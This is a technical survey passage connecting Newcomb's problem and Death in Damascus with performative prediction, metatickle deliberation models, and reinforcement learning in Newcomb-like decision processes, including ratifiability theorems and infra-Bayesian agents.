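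The performative risk is linear in θ. It decreases with θ when 1000(2q − 1) > 1, or q > 0.5005, and one-boxing is then optimal. Two-boxing is optimal when q is below 0.5005, and at exactly 0.5005 every mixture has the same risk.

Since z is either 0 or 1, the distance between the distributions for two models is the amount of probability that must move between 0 and 1 to turn one into the other. That amount is 2q − 1 times the difference between the two values of θ, so the sensitivity ε is 2q − 1. Steering outweighs learning when ε is above 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one. This is Jeffrey's condition for one-boxing to have the higher evidential value.

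| Accuracy q | Sensitivity ε | Average payoff of one-boxing | Average payoff of two-boxing | Stable | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| 0.5005 | 0.001 | $500,500 | $500,500 | Two boxes | Any mixture |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | $600,000 | $401,000 | Two boxes | One box |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | $900,000 | $101,000 | Two boxes | One box |
| 1 | 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | Two boxes | One box |

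If the player in Newcomb's problem chooses by tossing a coin, a predictor who foresees how it lands and one who knows only its bias leave the player with the same average payoff, as long as the million is in the box equally often. The averages match because the payoff is the sum of what the player takes from each box. In Death in Damascus, by contrast, it mattered whether Death could foresee how the traveller's coin would land.

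### Retraining to the worst model

An automated player that meets the predictor every day and retrains on its records might start as a one-boxer, with q = 0.9. In its records, the million is there on 90% of days, and taking both boxes would have paid $1,000 more every day, with or without the million. Full retraining therefore switches the player to two-boxing. The predictor foresees the switch, so the million now turns up on only 10% of days, and average daily income falls from $900,000 to $101,000. Retraining on the new records changes nothing, because two-boxing has the same $1,000 advantage in them.

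The player reaches the stable model in one step from any starting point. When q is above 0.5005, this is also the model with the highest performative risk, so no mixture would earn less. The switch gained $1,000 through learning, by fitting the records better, and lost $800,000 through steering, by changing the data.

Gradual retraining also leads to two-boxing. If each round lowers θ by 0.05, a one-boxer becomes a two-boxer after 20 rounds. Each round appears to raise the player's income by $50, based on its existing records, but actually lowers it by $39,950.

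Retraining converges quickly in Newcomb's problem, although the loss has no curvature. The data affect the size of the loss, but the same model always has the lowest loss. Decision theorists call such an option dominant. In the linear example of Perdomo and colleagues, retraining never converged because the best model depended on the data.

The theorem that bounds the distance between stable and optimal models by 2L_zε/γ is uninformative here, because a linear loss has zero curvature γ, which makes the bound infinite. The actual distance between the two models is 1, the largest possible.

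### Adding curvature

To see what the theorem would say, take smaller prizes and a predictor who is always right. The opaque box may hold 10, the transparent box holds 5, and the chance that the opaque box is full is θ. Now add a penalty of (λ/2)(θ − 1/2)² for straying from a fair coin toss:

DPR(θ, θ′) = −10θ − 5(1 − θ′) + (λ/2)(θ′ − 1/2)².

For the stable model, differentiate in θ′ alone and set the result to zero, so that 5 + λ(θ′ − 1/2) = 0. For the optimal model, put θ in both places first, which gives −5 + λ(θ − 1/2) = 0. If λ is at least 10, both solutions lie between 0 and 1:

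θ_PS = 1/2 − 5/λ and θ_PO = 1/2 + 5/λ.

The gap is 10/λ. With L_z = 10, ε = 1 and γ = λ, the theorem bounds it by 20/λ, twice its actual size.

| λ | Stable θ | Optimal θ | Gap | Bound | Average winnings, stable | Average winnings, optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 | 6.25 | 8.75 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 7.25 | 7.75 |

No two models can be more than 1 apart, so the bound is informative only when λ is above 20. A penalty that large makes this a different problem, and the two models are close because it pulls both towards a coin toss, which has an average payoff of 7.5.

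Perdomo and colleagues suggest such a penalty as a way to get near the lowest performative risk. Here the penalty raises the stable player's winnings from 5 to just under 7.5 at most, while a one-boxer wins 10. A penalty centred on θ = 1 would work much better. With λ = 100, the stable model would be θ = 0.95, with winnings of 9.75. But choosing that centre would require already knowing that one-boxing wins more.

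At λ = 10 the loss is strongly convex and the stable model is still the worst one available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves that this can happen in general, and by any margin. In its example, z always equals εθ and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². With β = γ = 1, ε = 0.75 and θ between −1 and 1, the best reply to θ is 0.75θ, so retraining shrinks θ towards 0, the only stable point. The performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0. A firm that starts at θ = 1 sees its loss rise every round, from −0.25 to −0.14 to −0.08. The sensitivity of 0.75 is below γ/β = 1, so the convergence theorem applies and guarantees convergence to the worst model. The closeness theorem only bounds the distance between the stable and optimal models by 1.5, and no model is more than 1 away from the stable one.

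In Newcomb's problem, the performative risk is convex however accurate the predictor is. In the earlier example it curves downwards, which makes the optimum hard to find by local search. Miller and colleagues show that the performative risk is convex if ε is at most γ/(2β), half the threshold for retraining, and the distribution map meets a condition they call mixture dominance. Roughly, the condition is that any fixed model does at least as badly on an even mixture of the data from two models as on the data from the model halfway between them. Newcomb's problem meets it because z is a yes-or-no outcome whose probability is linear in θ. The bound on ε also holds for any ε, because the data don't affect the slope of the loss in θ and β is therefore zero.

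A player who looks for the optimum will find it easily. Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method in which the learner estimates the distribution map, then minimizes the risk as though the estimate were true. The automated player could take one box for a few weeks and both boxes for a few weeks, record how often the million turned up each time, and fit a line through the two rates. If q is 0.9, its estimates would soon show that one-boxing earns more.

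### One story or two games

The automated player's experiment works because the predictor reacts to the model the player has deployed. In Nozick's story, the player chooses once, after the predictor has filled the boxes. Wolpert and Benford (2018), in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, argue that the story doesn't specify how the choice and the prediction are related, and that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games.

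They name the two reasoners Fearful and Realist. Fearful treats the predictor's accuracy, the probability of each prediction given each choice, as fixed and picks the probability of each choice. Realist treats the probability of each prediction as fixed and picks a choice that is independent of the prediction. Each correctly maximizes expected payoff in the game they assume. Fearful takes one box if the predictor is accurate enough, and Realist takes both. In performative notation, Fearful minimizes PR(θ), while Realist minimizes DPR(φ, θ′) over θ′ with φ held fixed.

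Wolpert and Benford then show that nobody can play both games at once. Suppose a person picks two boxes with probability 3/4, independently of the prediction, and the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability p. When the person takes one box, the predictor is right with probability p, and when the person takes both, it is right with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, so they can't both be 0.9. The exceptions are people who are certain to take one box or certain to take both, since then only one of the two probabilities applies. Wolpert and Benford remark in a footnote that being certain to take one box pays better than being certain to take both.

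They also call the predictor's accuracy irrelevant, meaning that the two games are incompatible at almost any accuracy. Accuracy still affects the best choice, since Fearful should take both boxes if q is below 0.5005.

The incompatibility matters for the decoupled risk. At q = 0.9, a two-boxer's loss on a one-boxer's data is computed with the million present 90% of the time. The person takes both boxes, so the predictor is right only 10% of the time. For Wolpert and Benford, this entry no longer describes a predictor with 90% accuracy. A causalist can answer that it isn't supposed to. The entry gives what someone expected to take one box would get by taking both. The 90% figure is how often the predictor is right about what people actually do, and it need not hold for acts they only consider.

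Neal (2026) objects in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that Realist's game, by making choice and prediction statistically independent, discards the defining feature of the problem, which is that the predictor has some skill. A prediction can depend statistically on a choice without depending on it causally, and causal decision theory needs only the lack of causal dependence to recommend two boxes. If he is right, Realist and Fearful can agree on the joint distribution and still disagree about which averages to take from it, so stating the distribution precisely doesn't end the dispute.

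Wolpert and Benford are more convincing when they say that the story needs interpreting. Their mathematics doesn't represent time, and they point out that it stays the same if the "prediction" comes after the choice, even if the predictor simply watches. But a causalist would treat the two versions differently, because if the predictor watches and then fills the box, taking one box causes the million to be there. Performative prediction also distinguishes the two versions, because its distribution map is causal. If we apply this strictly to the one-off choice, the map is constant, since nothing the chooser does now can alter the box. The problem is then ordinary supervised learning, and two-boxing is both stable and optimal. The result that one-boxing is optimal comes from reading D(θ) as the distribution to expect given the choice, or from assuming a predictor that responds to deployed models.

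Neal thinks the answer depends on how the predictor works. He describes predictors that could exist today, which would use ordinary statistical patterns in people's histories and be accurate enough for the two theories to conflict. He argues that people who face these predictors should take both boxes. He thinks near-perfect accuracy, however, would require simulating the person's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, you can't tell whether you are the simulation, so your choice might determine whether the box is filled. He concludes that causal decision theory then recommends taking one box.

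If the predictor runs several unreliable simulations, Neal finds that randomizing may be best. A simplified case shows how a mixture can win. Suppose the predictor simulates you three times, perfectly except that each run makes its own random choice, and adds the million if at least two runs take one box. If you take one box with probability θ, the chance of the million is 3θ² − 2θ³, which is not linear in θ. Your average payoff is highest when θ(1 − θ) = 1/6000, which means taking both boxes about once in 6,000 times. This earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box.

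### Deliberators who treat acts as evidence

Some philosophers hold that an evidentialist who thinks hard enough will take both boxes without adopting causal decision theory. Their argument starts from a tickle, a reliable signal of the underlying state. In Huttegger's illustration, your left little finger tickles exactly when the million is in the box. Once you have noticed whether it tickles, your choice gives you no further evidence about what the box contains. The evidential values of the two acts then differ only by the $1,000 in the transparent box, so an evidentialist takes both boxes.

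Real fingers don't behave like this, but Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a rational person always has a substitute, which he called a metatickle. Something in you must lead both to the prediction and to your choice, or the predictor could not do its job. If you are rational, it can influence your choice only through your beliefs and desires. You know what those are. Given this knowledge, T, your choice tells you nothing more about the common cause, and so nothing more about the box:

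P(million | one box & T) = P(million | both boxes & T).

The same reasoning applies to Fisher's smoking gene. If the gene makes people smoke by making them want to, a smoker who knows how much he wants a cigarette already has whatever evidence about the gene his smoking could give him. Jeffrey's own version of the argument, from 1981, does not assume a common cause. He held that people act on the beliefs they have at the end of deliberation, and that by then the act adds nothing to those beliefs.

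This is the screening condition that Jeffrey's test for ratifiability requires, with T in place of the final decision. An evidentialist who satisfies it evaluates both acts on the same data instead of each act on its own data, so the comparison is within a row of the grid of decoupled risks rather than along the diagonal.

David Lewis conceded that the argument shows no fully rational agent can face a Newcomb problem, but thought a decision theory should also advise people who don't know their own minds. Huttegger replies that any normative theory, including causal decision theory, idealizes its users. A different difficulty comes from one of Neal's conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem, which is that nothing a person knows while deliberating, including any inclination they notice in themselves, should change how likely they think the predictor is to be right given each choice. This condition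 rules out a metatickle unless the predictor is no better than chance. So Eells and Neal don't disagree about what someone with a metatickle should do, though Eells would say that a rational deliberator can't stay in the situation Neal describes.

Skyrms found that deliberation may not end at two-boxing even if all of Eells's assumptions hold. His rule moves the deliberator towards whichever act currently looks better. Suppose the gap between the two conditional probabilities of the million closes as the deliberator becomes certain of either act. For example, let x be the probability of taking both boxes and let the gap be 3.2x(1 − x), which is 0.8 for someone completely undecided. In thousands of dollars, one-boxing is better by 1000 times the gap, minus 1, so it looks better until the gap shrinks to 0.001, when x is about 0.03%. Below that, two-boxing looks better and x rises again. Deliberation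 therefore settles there, with the deliberator almost sure of one-boxing but, as Skyrms put it, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". To end up at two-boxing, one would have to start more than 99.96% sure of it.

Eells responded with a model in which the deliberator feels some urgency to act and so avoids getting stuck. Huttegger thinks this amounts to a new decision theory, because evidential decision theory does not count urgency among a person's preferences. He instead changes Skyrms's assumption that the gap between the two conditional probabilities closes as the deliberator becomes more certain about the act. A deliberator might also learn about their own state of mind while still undecided. Huttegger's model therefore keeps Skyrms's rule but also moves the two probabilities towards each other as deliberation goes on, whatever the current leaning, and once they meet they stay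 equal.

The deliberator may lean towards one box at first, but once the gap falls below 0.001, two-boxing looks better from then on. Skyrms's sticking point is no longer an equilibrium, because the gap keeps closing there too. Every path that starts undecided ends in certainty of two-boxing.

This can take a long time. Suppose the gap starts at 0.8 and halves every minute. The deliberator's leaning towards one box grows for the first 9.6 minutes, then starts to shrink. But one-boxing's advantage starts at $799,000, while two-boxing's later advantage never exceeds $1,000. If the log odds change in proportion to the difference in value, the deliberator needs about 19 hours just to return to the initial leaning, however strongly the odds respond. Huttegger's result concerns the limit of idealized deliberation, and someone who had to decide within an hour might well take one box.

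The gap also has to close almost completely, from 0.8 to below 0.001. Given everything they have learned about themselves, the deliberator must think the predictor is right less than 50.05% of the time. Huttegger accepts that this may not happen. If the deliberator believes the predictor knows more about how they choose than they can find out by reflection, some correlation will remain, and they may end up taking one box. He describes such a person as not acting with integrity, since something other than their beliefs, desires and decision rule affects what they do. He adds that a causalist in this position would still take both boxes but might be choosing correctly for the wrong reasons.

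### Why the same model behaves differently in Damascus

Huttegger claims that evidentialists and causalists conflict only when a deliberator expects not to be fully effective as an agent. Khan replies by applying his model to a version of Death in Damascus where survival is worth 10 units and fleeing reduces the payoff by 1. In this version, the model can end at either city even when the correlation disappears completely.

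A comparison of the formulas shows why. In Newcomb's problem the evidential advantage of one box over two, in thousands of dollars, is

1000 × [P(million | one box) − P(million | both boxes)] − 1.

In Khan's version of Death in Damascus, the evidential advantage of fleeing over staying is

9 − 10 × [P(Death in Aleppo | flee) + P(Death in Aleppo | stay)].

The choice in Newcomb's problem depends on the difference between the two conditional probabilities, which Huttegger's process removes. Whatever the starting beliefs, the difference eventually drops below 0.001 and the agent prefers two-boxing. In Damascus the choice depends on the sum of the two probabilities. If they approach each other at the same rate, which Khan considers the most plausible version, their sum never changes, so the traveller prefers the same city at the end of deliberation as at the beginning.

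Khan pictures this as a "plane of indifference" in a cube with one axis for the probability of fleeing and one for each conditional probability. In Damascus, the sum is 0.9 on this plane, and paths towards independence run alongside it without crossing. In Newcomb's problem, the difference is 0.001 on the plane, and every such path that starts on the one-boxing side crosses it.

If Death is equally reliable in both cities, the sum is always 1, and the traveller stays in Damascus. But suppose Death is right 95% of the time about people who stay and 80% of the time about people who flee. The sum is then 0.05 + 0.80 = 0.85, and the traveller flees. At the start, fleeing is worth 1 and staying 0.5. At the end, when the traveller thinks there is a 42.5% chance that Death is in Aleppo whatever the traveller does, fleeing is worth 4.75 and staying 4.25, so the advantage of fleeing is still 0.5.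 A higher cost of fleeing lowers the threshold. At a cost of 5, the traveller would flee only if the sum were below 0.5.

If the two probabilities don't move at the same rate, the way they converge can decide the choice. Suppose Death is right 99% of the time. A traveller who raised the lower probability to match the higher one would end up nearly sure that Death is in Aleppo, and would stay. One who lowered the higher probability would end up nearly sure that Death is in Damascus, and would flee. Khan sees no reason to trust one estimate over the other, since both come from the same record. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% predictor, the same adjustments would change only how much a two-boxer expects to win, which would be $991,000 after the first and $11,000 after the second.

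Khan concludes that the metatickle approach has so far failed to reconcile evidential and causal decision theory. Whether it has failed depends on which causalist we compare with the evidentialist. Once the correlation is gone, both theories use the same probabilities, so a causalist who shared the traveller's final beliefs would choose the same city. The evidentialist disagrees with a causalist who keeps treating a leaning towards Aleppo as evidence that Death is there, and who therefore ends at a mixture.

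### A learner whose data already fix the state

A retrained learner doesn't need a metatickle, because it compares models on records that show whether the million was there. The screening condition that Huttegger's deliberator approaches over hours of reflection holds for the learner in the first round. The learner is like someone who enters the room after the predictor has filled the boxes and can see inside them.

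The learner and the deliberator both end up two-boxing, but with different beliefs about the million. In the simplest version of Huttegger's model, the probabilities of the million given each act always add up to 1, so they can be equal only at 1/2. The deliberator then expects to win $501,000, although two-boxers who face a 90% predictor win $101,000 on average. Huttegger calls the 1/2 an artifact of assuming that the probabilities add up to 1. With further assumptions, his deliberator becomes certain that the opaque box is empty, which is also wrong for a 90% predictor. The learner estimates the probability from data that its own two-boxing produced, so it correctly expects the million 10% of the time.

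In the Death in Damascus problem, the deliberating traveller settles on one city, while full retraining keeps switching between the two because it treats Death's location as fixed only for the current round.

Neal excludes learners like the automated player from his version of Newcomb's problem. His participants have no reason to care how their choice might affect later predictions, and he thinks this probably means that nobody may take part twice. The automated player takes part every day, and its choices affect what the predictor does next. Full retraining doesn't account for this effect, and in each round it makes the choice that would be best for someone playing only once. The records, an echo chamber in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, don't correct this. They show the million in the box on one day in ten, and two-boxing was the better choice on each of those days.

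This learner sees the contents of the opaque box, so it can work out what either choice would have paid. Many learning agents see only the reward for the choice they made, but Bell and colleagues show that a large class of them can still converge only to ratifiable policies.

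## Agents that learn from reward in Newcomb-like environments

An agent that sees only the reward for its own choice has to try the alternatives to learn their rewards. Bell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that picks a careful or an aggressive driving style at random each morning. Other drivers don't know which style it picked, so they treat it the same either way. This trial would probably favour careful driving, which prevents accidents and adds little travel time. But if many cars drove carefully every day, other drivers would learn that they could cut these cars off, making them much slower than in the trial. Bell and colleagues cite reports of people already bullying timid cars in this way.

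### Rewards that depend on the policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the rewards its actions bring. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which the agent takes an action in some state, receives a reward and moves to the next state. The probabilities of each reward and next state depend only on the current state and the action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Bell and colleagues define a more general model, the Newcomblike decision process, in which the reward and next state can also depend directly on π.

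Most of their examples have a single state, so the agent faces the same choice again and again. Write π(a) for the probability of action a, and q_π(a) for the average reward of taking a while the policy is π. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing, the transparent box holds 5, and the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability that the policy takes one box:

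q_π(one box) = 10π(one box)

q_π(both boxes) = 10π(one box) + 5.

As with the mixtures in Death in Damascus, the policy is the decision and the action drawn from it is the act. Jeffrey needed strokes and other slips to separate the two, but an agent that randomizes separates them every time it acts. Even an action with probability zero has a value q_π(a), just as Skyrms's U(B | A) gives a value to acts one has decided against. The decoupled performative risk of scoring policy π′ in the environment that π produces is therefore

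DPR(π, π′) = −Σ_a π′(a) q_π(a).

A value-learning agent doesn't know q_π. It keeps an estimate Q(a) for each action, and after taking a and receiving reward r it updates the estimate:

new Q(a) = (1 − α) Q(a) + αr.

The learning rate α sets how much the latest reward r counts. When there are several states, Q-learning, a common method, adds to r the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

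The agent also needs a rule for choosing actions. An epsilon-greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except in a small share of rounds, when it tries another. A softmax agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/τ). At a high temperature τ it chooses almost evenly, and as τ falls it concentrates on the action with the highest estimate. Like the epsilon-greedy agent, it has no model of the predictor.

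### Where a learner can settle

Bell and colleagues define two kinds of ratifiable policy. A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it might take has the highest q_π, which is the test for mixtures from Death in Damascus. It is weakly ratifiable if all the actions it might take have the same q_π, even if other actions have a higher one.

In a one-state problem, strong ratifiability is the same as performative stability, because minimizing the loss in the environment that π produces means taking only actions with the highest q_π.

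Their Theorem 2 covers agents that meet two conditions. First, the chance of taking an action whose estimated value is clearly below the best must shrink to zero. Second, if the policy converges, the estimates must converge to the true values under the policy it converges to. If such an agent's policy converges, it converges to a strongly ratifiable policy.

To prove this, suppose the policy converges to π, and some action is worth δ less than the best one under π. The estimates approach the true values, so eventually this action's estimate is at least δ/2 below the highest. From then on, the probability of taking it shrinks to zero, so π can't include it. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a learner can't settle on taking one box 80% of the time. Under that policy, one box would be worth 8 and both boxes 13, so once its estimates were close to those values, the learner would nearly always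 take both. The same argument excludes every policy except always taking both boxes.

Q-learning and related methods that keep a separate estimate for each state and action meet the condition on the estimates if the environment responds continuously to the policy, the agent keeps trying every action, and the learning rates shrink at a suitable speed.

By Theorem 3, a continuous environment always has a ratifiable mixture, and this also holds with many states. If we fix the environment that π produces, we get an ordinary Markov decision process with its own set of optimal policies, so Kakutani's theorem applies as before.

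If the agent stops exploring, its estimates may be wrong for actions it no longer tries. Theorem 5 then guarantees only weak ratifiability. Every policy that always takes the same action is weakly ratifiable, because the policy contains no other action to compare it with. A learner that settles on one-boxing before it has tried two-boxing can therefore one-box forever and earn 10 each time. If it did try two-boxing, the evidence would make it switch, and it would then earn 5 each time.

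Giving up exploration doesn't always preserve the best policy, though. In another of their examples, the reward for both actions falls steeply as the policy moves away from an even mixture, and the first action always gives 1 more than the second. The best policy takes the first action 50.5% of the time, but it isn't even weakly ratifiable because the two actions it mixes have different values.

### Learners that don't settle

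Theorem 2 doesn't guarantee that a learner in Newcomb's problem ends up taking both boxes, because its policy may never converge. The paper doesn't work through this case, but the dynamics are easy to follow for an epsilon-greedy agent that tries the other option in 1% of rounds and estimates each option's value as the plain average of its past rewards.

An agent that starts out favouring one box gets an average reward of 9.9 from it, and 14.9 when it occasionally tries both boxes. Once its estimate for both boxes passes 9.9, it switches to favouring them. The predictor then expects two-boxing, so taking both boxes yields only 5.1 on average, the estimate drops, and the agent switches back. Each exploratory try of both boxes raises the estimate by about as much as each round of favouring them lowers it, so there is roughly one of each per hundred rounds. The agent therefore takes one box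 about 98% of the time and averages about 9.9 per round. An agent that starts out favouring both boxes gets 5.1 from them and 0.1 when it occasionally tries one box, so it never switches.

If the exploration rate falls slowly to zero, the share of rounds in which the first agent one-boxes approaches 100%, but its policy keeps jumping briefly to two-boxing and never converges. This is consistent with Theorem 2. It is also consistent with Bell and colleagues' proof that, in one-state problems, if such an agent takes several actions a positive share of the time in the long run, those actions must pay equally well when each is played constantly. One-boxing constantly pays 10 and two-boxing constantly pays 5, so the agent can't keep doing both a positive share of the time. It can still two-box infinitely often, as long as the share of rounds in which it does so falls to zero.

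In Death in Damascus, an epsilon-greedy agent can't converge, because the only ratifiable policy is a mixture and the agent always strongly favours one city. A softmax agent can approach a mixture. To test whether it does, Bell and colleagues used the version with uneven payoffs, where the ratifiable mixture goes to Aleppo with probability 2/3. They lowered the temperature as n^(−c) after n steps, so a larger exponent c means faster cooling. They counted a run as a success if the agent's estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 steps. This threshold lies between Aleppo's value at the equilibrium, 6.67, and the 5 that an agent stuck in Aleppo gets.

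They ran 20,000 simulations for each exponent that is a multiple of 0.025, and 510,000 for each multiple of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55. The agent reliably reached the mixture if it cooled slowly enough. The success-rate curve has a kink at an exponent of 0.5, which they consider real but don't explain.

The cooling speed determines how soon the agent stops visiting the city that looks worse. With an exponent of 0.3, the temperature after 5,000 steps is about 0.08, and a city whose estimate is 0.1 lower still gets 22% of the visits. With an exponent of 0.5, the temperature is about 0.014, and that city gets fewer than one visit in a thousand.

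Slow cooling doesn't always help. Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem, which has three actions and in which the average reward of action i is

π(a_{i+1}) + 8788 π(a_i) × (π(a_1) − 1/4)(π(a_2) − 1/4)(π(a_3) − 1/4).

The action after the third is the first, and the second term applies only if all three probabilities are at least 1/4. The environment is continuous, so a strongly ratifiable policy must exist, and the only one chooses each action with probability 1/3. But near that policy the second term is large and gives the most reward to whichever action is already most likely. With probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the rewards are 2.05, 2.00 and 2.01, so the learner becomes even more likely to choose the first action. Once some probability falls below 1/4, only the first term is left, and each action's reward rises with the probability of the next action, so the learner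 has no other policy to converge to.

By Theorem 6, a softmax agent whose temperature falls to zero will almost surely not converge here if it keeps exploring and uses the same learning rate for every action. By Theorem 2, it could converge only to the even mixture, which would require the differences between its estimates to shrink to zero. Near the even mixture, however, those differences grow on average. Retraining likewise moves forecasts away from 60% in the bank-run example, but those forecasts can move to 10% or 90%.

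The remaining evidence of non-convergence is experimental. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, the opponent chooses each move with the same probabilities as the agent, and the agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Bell and colleagues plotted five runs of a slowly cooling softmax agent and five of an epsilon-greedy agent with a 1% exploration rate. The epsilon-greedy agents swung between the moves in cycles that kept getting longer. Bell and colleagues conjecture that softmax policies don't converge in this game and that for epsilon-greedy agents even the fraction of rounds in which they play each move never settles, but they couldn't prove either claim. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the policy, some value-learning agents learn to play each move with equal probability.

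### What the predictor tracks and what the learner values

The outcome in Newcomb's problem changes if the predictor foresees the action itself. If it is right 90% of the time about each action, even when the agent randomizes, taking one box yields an average reward of 9 and taking both yields 6, whatever the policy. This is an ordinary Markov decision process, as Bell and colleagues point out, and a value-learning agent that explores enough will learn to take one box.

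The algorithm is the same in both versions, but it learns from different data. When the predictor tracks the policy, the agent explores taking both boxes in rounds where the predictor expected it to favour one box. When the predictor tracks the action, each try of both boxes comes with a prediction of that try. The state is then correlated with the act rather than the decision, as in van Fraassen's version of the prisoner's dilemma, so comparing actions amounts to comparing their evidential values. Bell and colleagues consider the policy version more realistic for AI systems, since a program can randomize, at least approximately, and still have predictable probabilities.

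A learner that assigns values to whole policies also learns to one-box, because constant one-boxing earns 10 and constant two-boxing earns 5. It compares diagonal entries in the grid of decoupled risks, because it scores each policy only on the rewards that policy produced. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, shows that choosing whatever has worked best before results in evidential decision theory.

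The same comparison can arise through natural selection. *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem* (Albert and Heiner 2003, first circulated in 2001) models a population of players whose type the predictors can observe. Players who take their own predictability into account when calculating expected utility take one box, and those who ignore it take both. Evolution favours the one-boxers because the predictors respond to each player's type, so one-boxers earn more.

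Such a learner finds only the best of the policies it considers. In the uneven Death in Damascus, an agent that compared only "always Aleppo" and "always Damascus" would choose Aleppo and earn 5, while a mixture of the two earns 6.67. Trying every policy is impractical when there are many states. Bell and colleagues mention recent methods that learn to predict a policy's expected reward from the policy itself. These methods could in principle avoid the problem, but Bell and colleagues leave open how practical they are.

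### Infra-Bayesian agents

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper, tests an agent that chooses among policies in this way. It builds on infra-Bayesianism, a theory from AI alignment research for agents whose hypotheses can't include a full description of the world. Where such an agent has no basis for assigning probabilities, it keeps a set of possible environments and rates each policy by its expected reward in the worst of them.

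In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. The predictor reads the agent's policy with an accuracy between 50% and 100%. One-boxing is the best policy when the accuracy exceeds 55%, and two-boxing when it is lower. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes at each accuracy, the agent consistently picked the best policy. The paper reports that the agent also did so in Death in Damascus and the Coordination Game, but gives no numbers for either. The Coordination Game comes from Bell and colleagues and has the same structure as Skyrms's nice demon.

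The Newcomb test doesn't use the distinctive part of infra-Bayesian decision theory, though Aryal and colleagues present the result as a success for the theory. As they acknowledge, the agent had nothing to learn, because they gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. With only one possible environment, the worst-case expected reward is the ordinary expected reward. Any agent that computed the expected reward of each candidate policy, including the predictor's response, would choose the same policies. The experiment therefore tests the search for the performative optimum when the distribution map is known.

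The worst-case rule made a difference in another of their tests, which involved no predictor. In some worlds, the arm of a slot machine that paid most often also carried a risk of losing 1,000. When nearly all worlds were risky but an ordinary Bayesian agent started out 99% sure that they were safe, its median regret was 610, against 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When nearly all worlds were safe and the Bayesian agent's starting beliefs were accurate, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution raised its regret to 39.6, against 0.4 for the Bayesian agent.

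### Performatively stable policies

Perdomo and colleagues noted that reinforcement learning can be seen as a case of performative prediction, where full retraining means collecting data under one policy and then finding the best policy for those data offline. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) later developed the idea for environments with many states in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*. In their setting, deploying a policy π changes the rewards and the transition probabilities, and stability and optimality mean the same as before but apply to policies instead of models.

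They show that stable and optimal policies can differ even with one state. If the agent takes action a with probability θ, then a pays 1/2 − εθ and b pays 1/2 + εθ. Always taking b is stable and earns 1/2 per step. Taking a with probability 1/4 earns 1/2 + ε/8, but b then pays more than a, so judging by its current data, the agent would do better to drop a entirely.

Mandal and colleagues distinguish their work from that of Bell and colleagues, whose environments depend "non-deterministically" on the policy. They think this leaves no notion of equilibrium, which seems to be a misunderstanding. Outcomes in a Newcomblike decision process are random, but the policy determines their probabilities, and Bell and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3 that an equilibrium exists. Both this proof and Mandal and colleagues' own existence proof use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem.

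They also prove that full retraining converges to a stable policy if one adds a large enough quadratic penalty to the objective. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and sensitivities of 0.01 for both rewards and transitions, their proof requires a penalty weight above about 2 million. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward can't exceed 10, so the penalty would dominate the objective. A much smaller weight may also be enough for convergence. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) proves a similar result for environments that take several rounds to adjust.

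In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) aim for the optimum instead. Their algorithm deploys slightly different policies, measures how the total reward changes, and uses the differences to estimate the full gradient, including the steering term that retraining leaves out. They prove that it reaches the performatively optimal policy in polynomial time, again provided that a penalty outweighs the environment's response. The penalty here rewards randomness, so the algorithm reaches the optimum of the penalized objective.

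All these guarantees fail if the environment can respond abruptly. For supervised learning, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo) shows that a learner can still achieve stability on average by drawing its model at random from a mixture. The environment then responds to the model drawn, not to the mixture.

Choosing a policy at random helps with the abrupt version of Death in Damascus, in which Death always visits the more likely city (Damascus if the chances are equal) and no policy is ratifiable. Suppose the traveller draws one of two policies each day. Two times in three, he goes to Aleppo with probability just above 1/2, so Death is in Aleppo. Otherwise he tosses a fair coin, and Death is in Damascus. His average payoff is about 2/3 × 7.5 + 1/3 × 5 = 6.67. Against the same pattern of visits by Death, always going to Aleppo or always staying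 in Damascus would also average 6.67. The mixture is therefore stable up to an arbitrarily small error.

With many states, this remedy can fail. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) defines two kinds of stability for a mixture of policies. A mixture is globally stable if no single policy would do better, on average, in the environments the mixture produces, and locally stable if no small shift in its policies would improve the average reward. Mandal proves that a learner can reach local stability, however abruptly the environment responds, by raising an action's probability in each state according to how much reward it brings and how often the agent visits that state.

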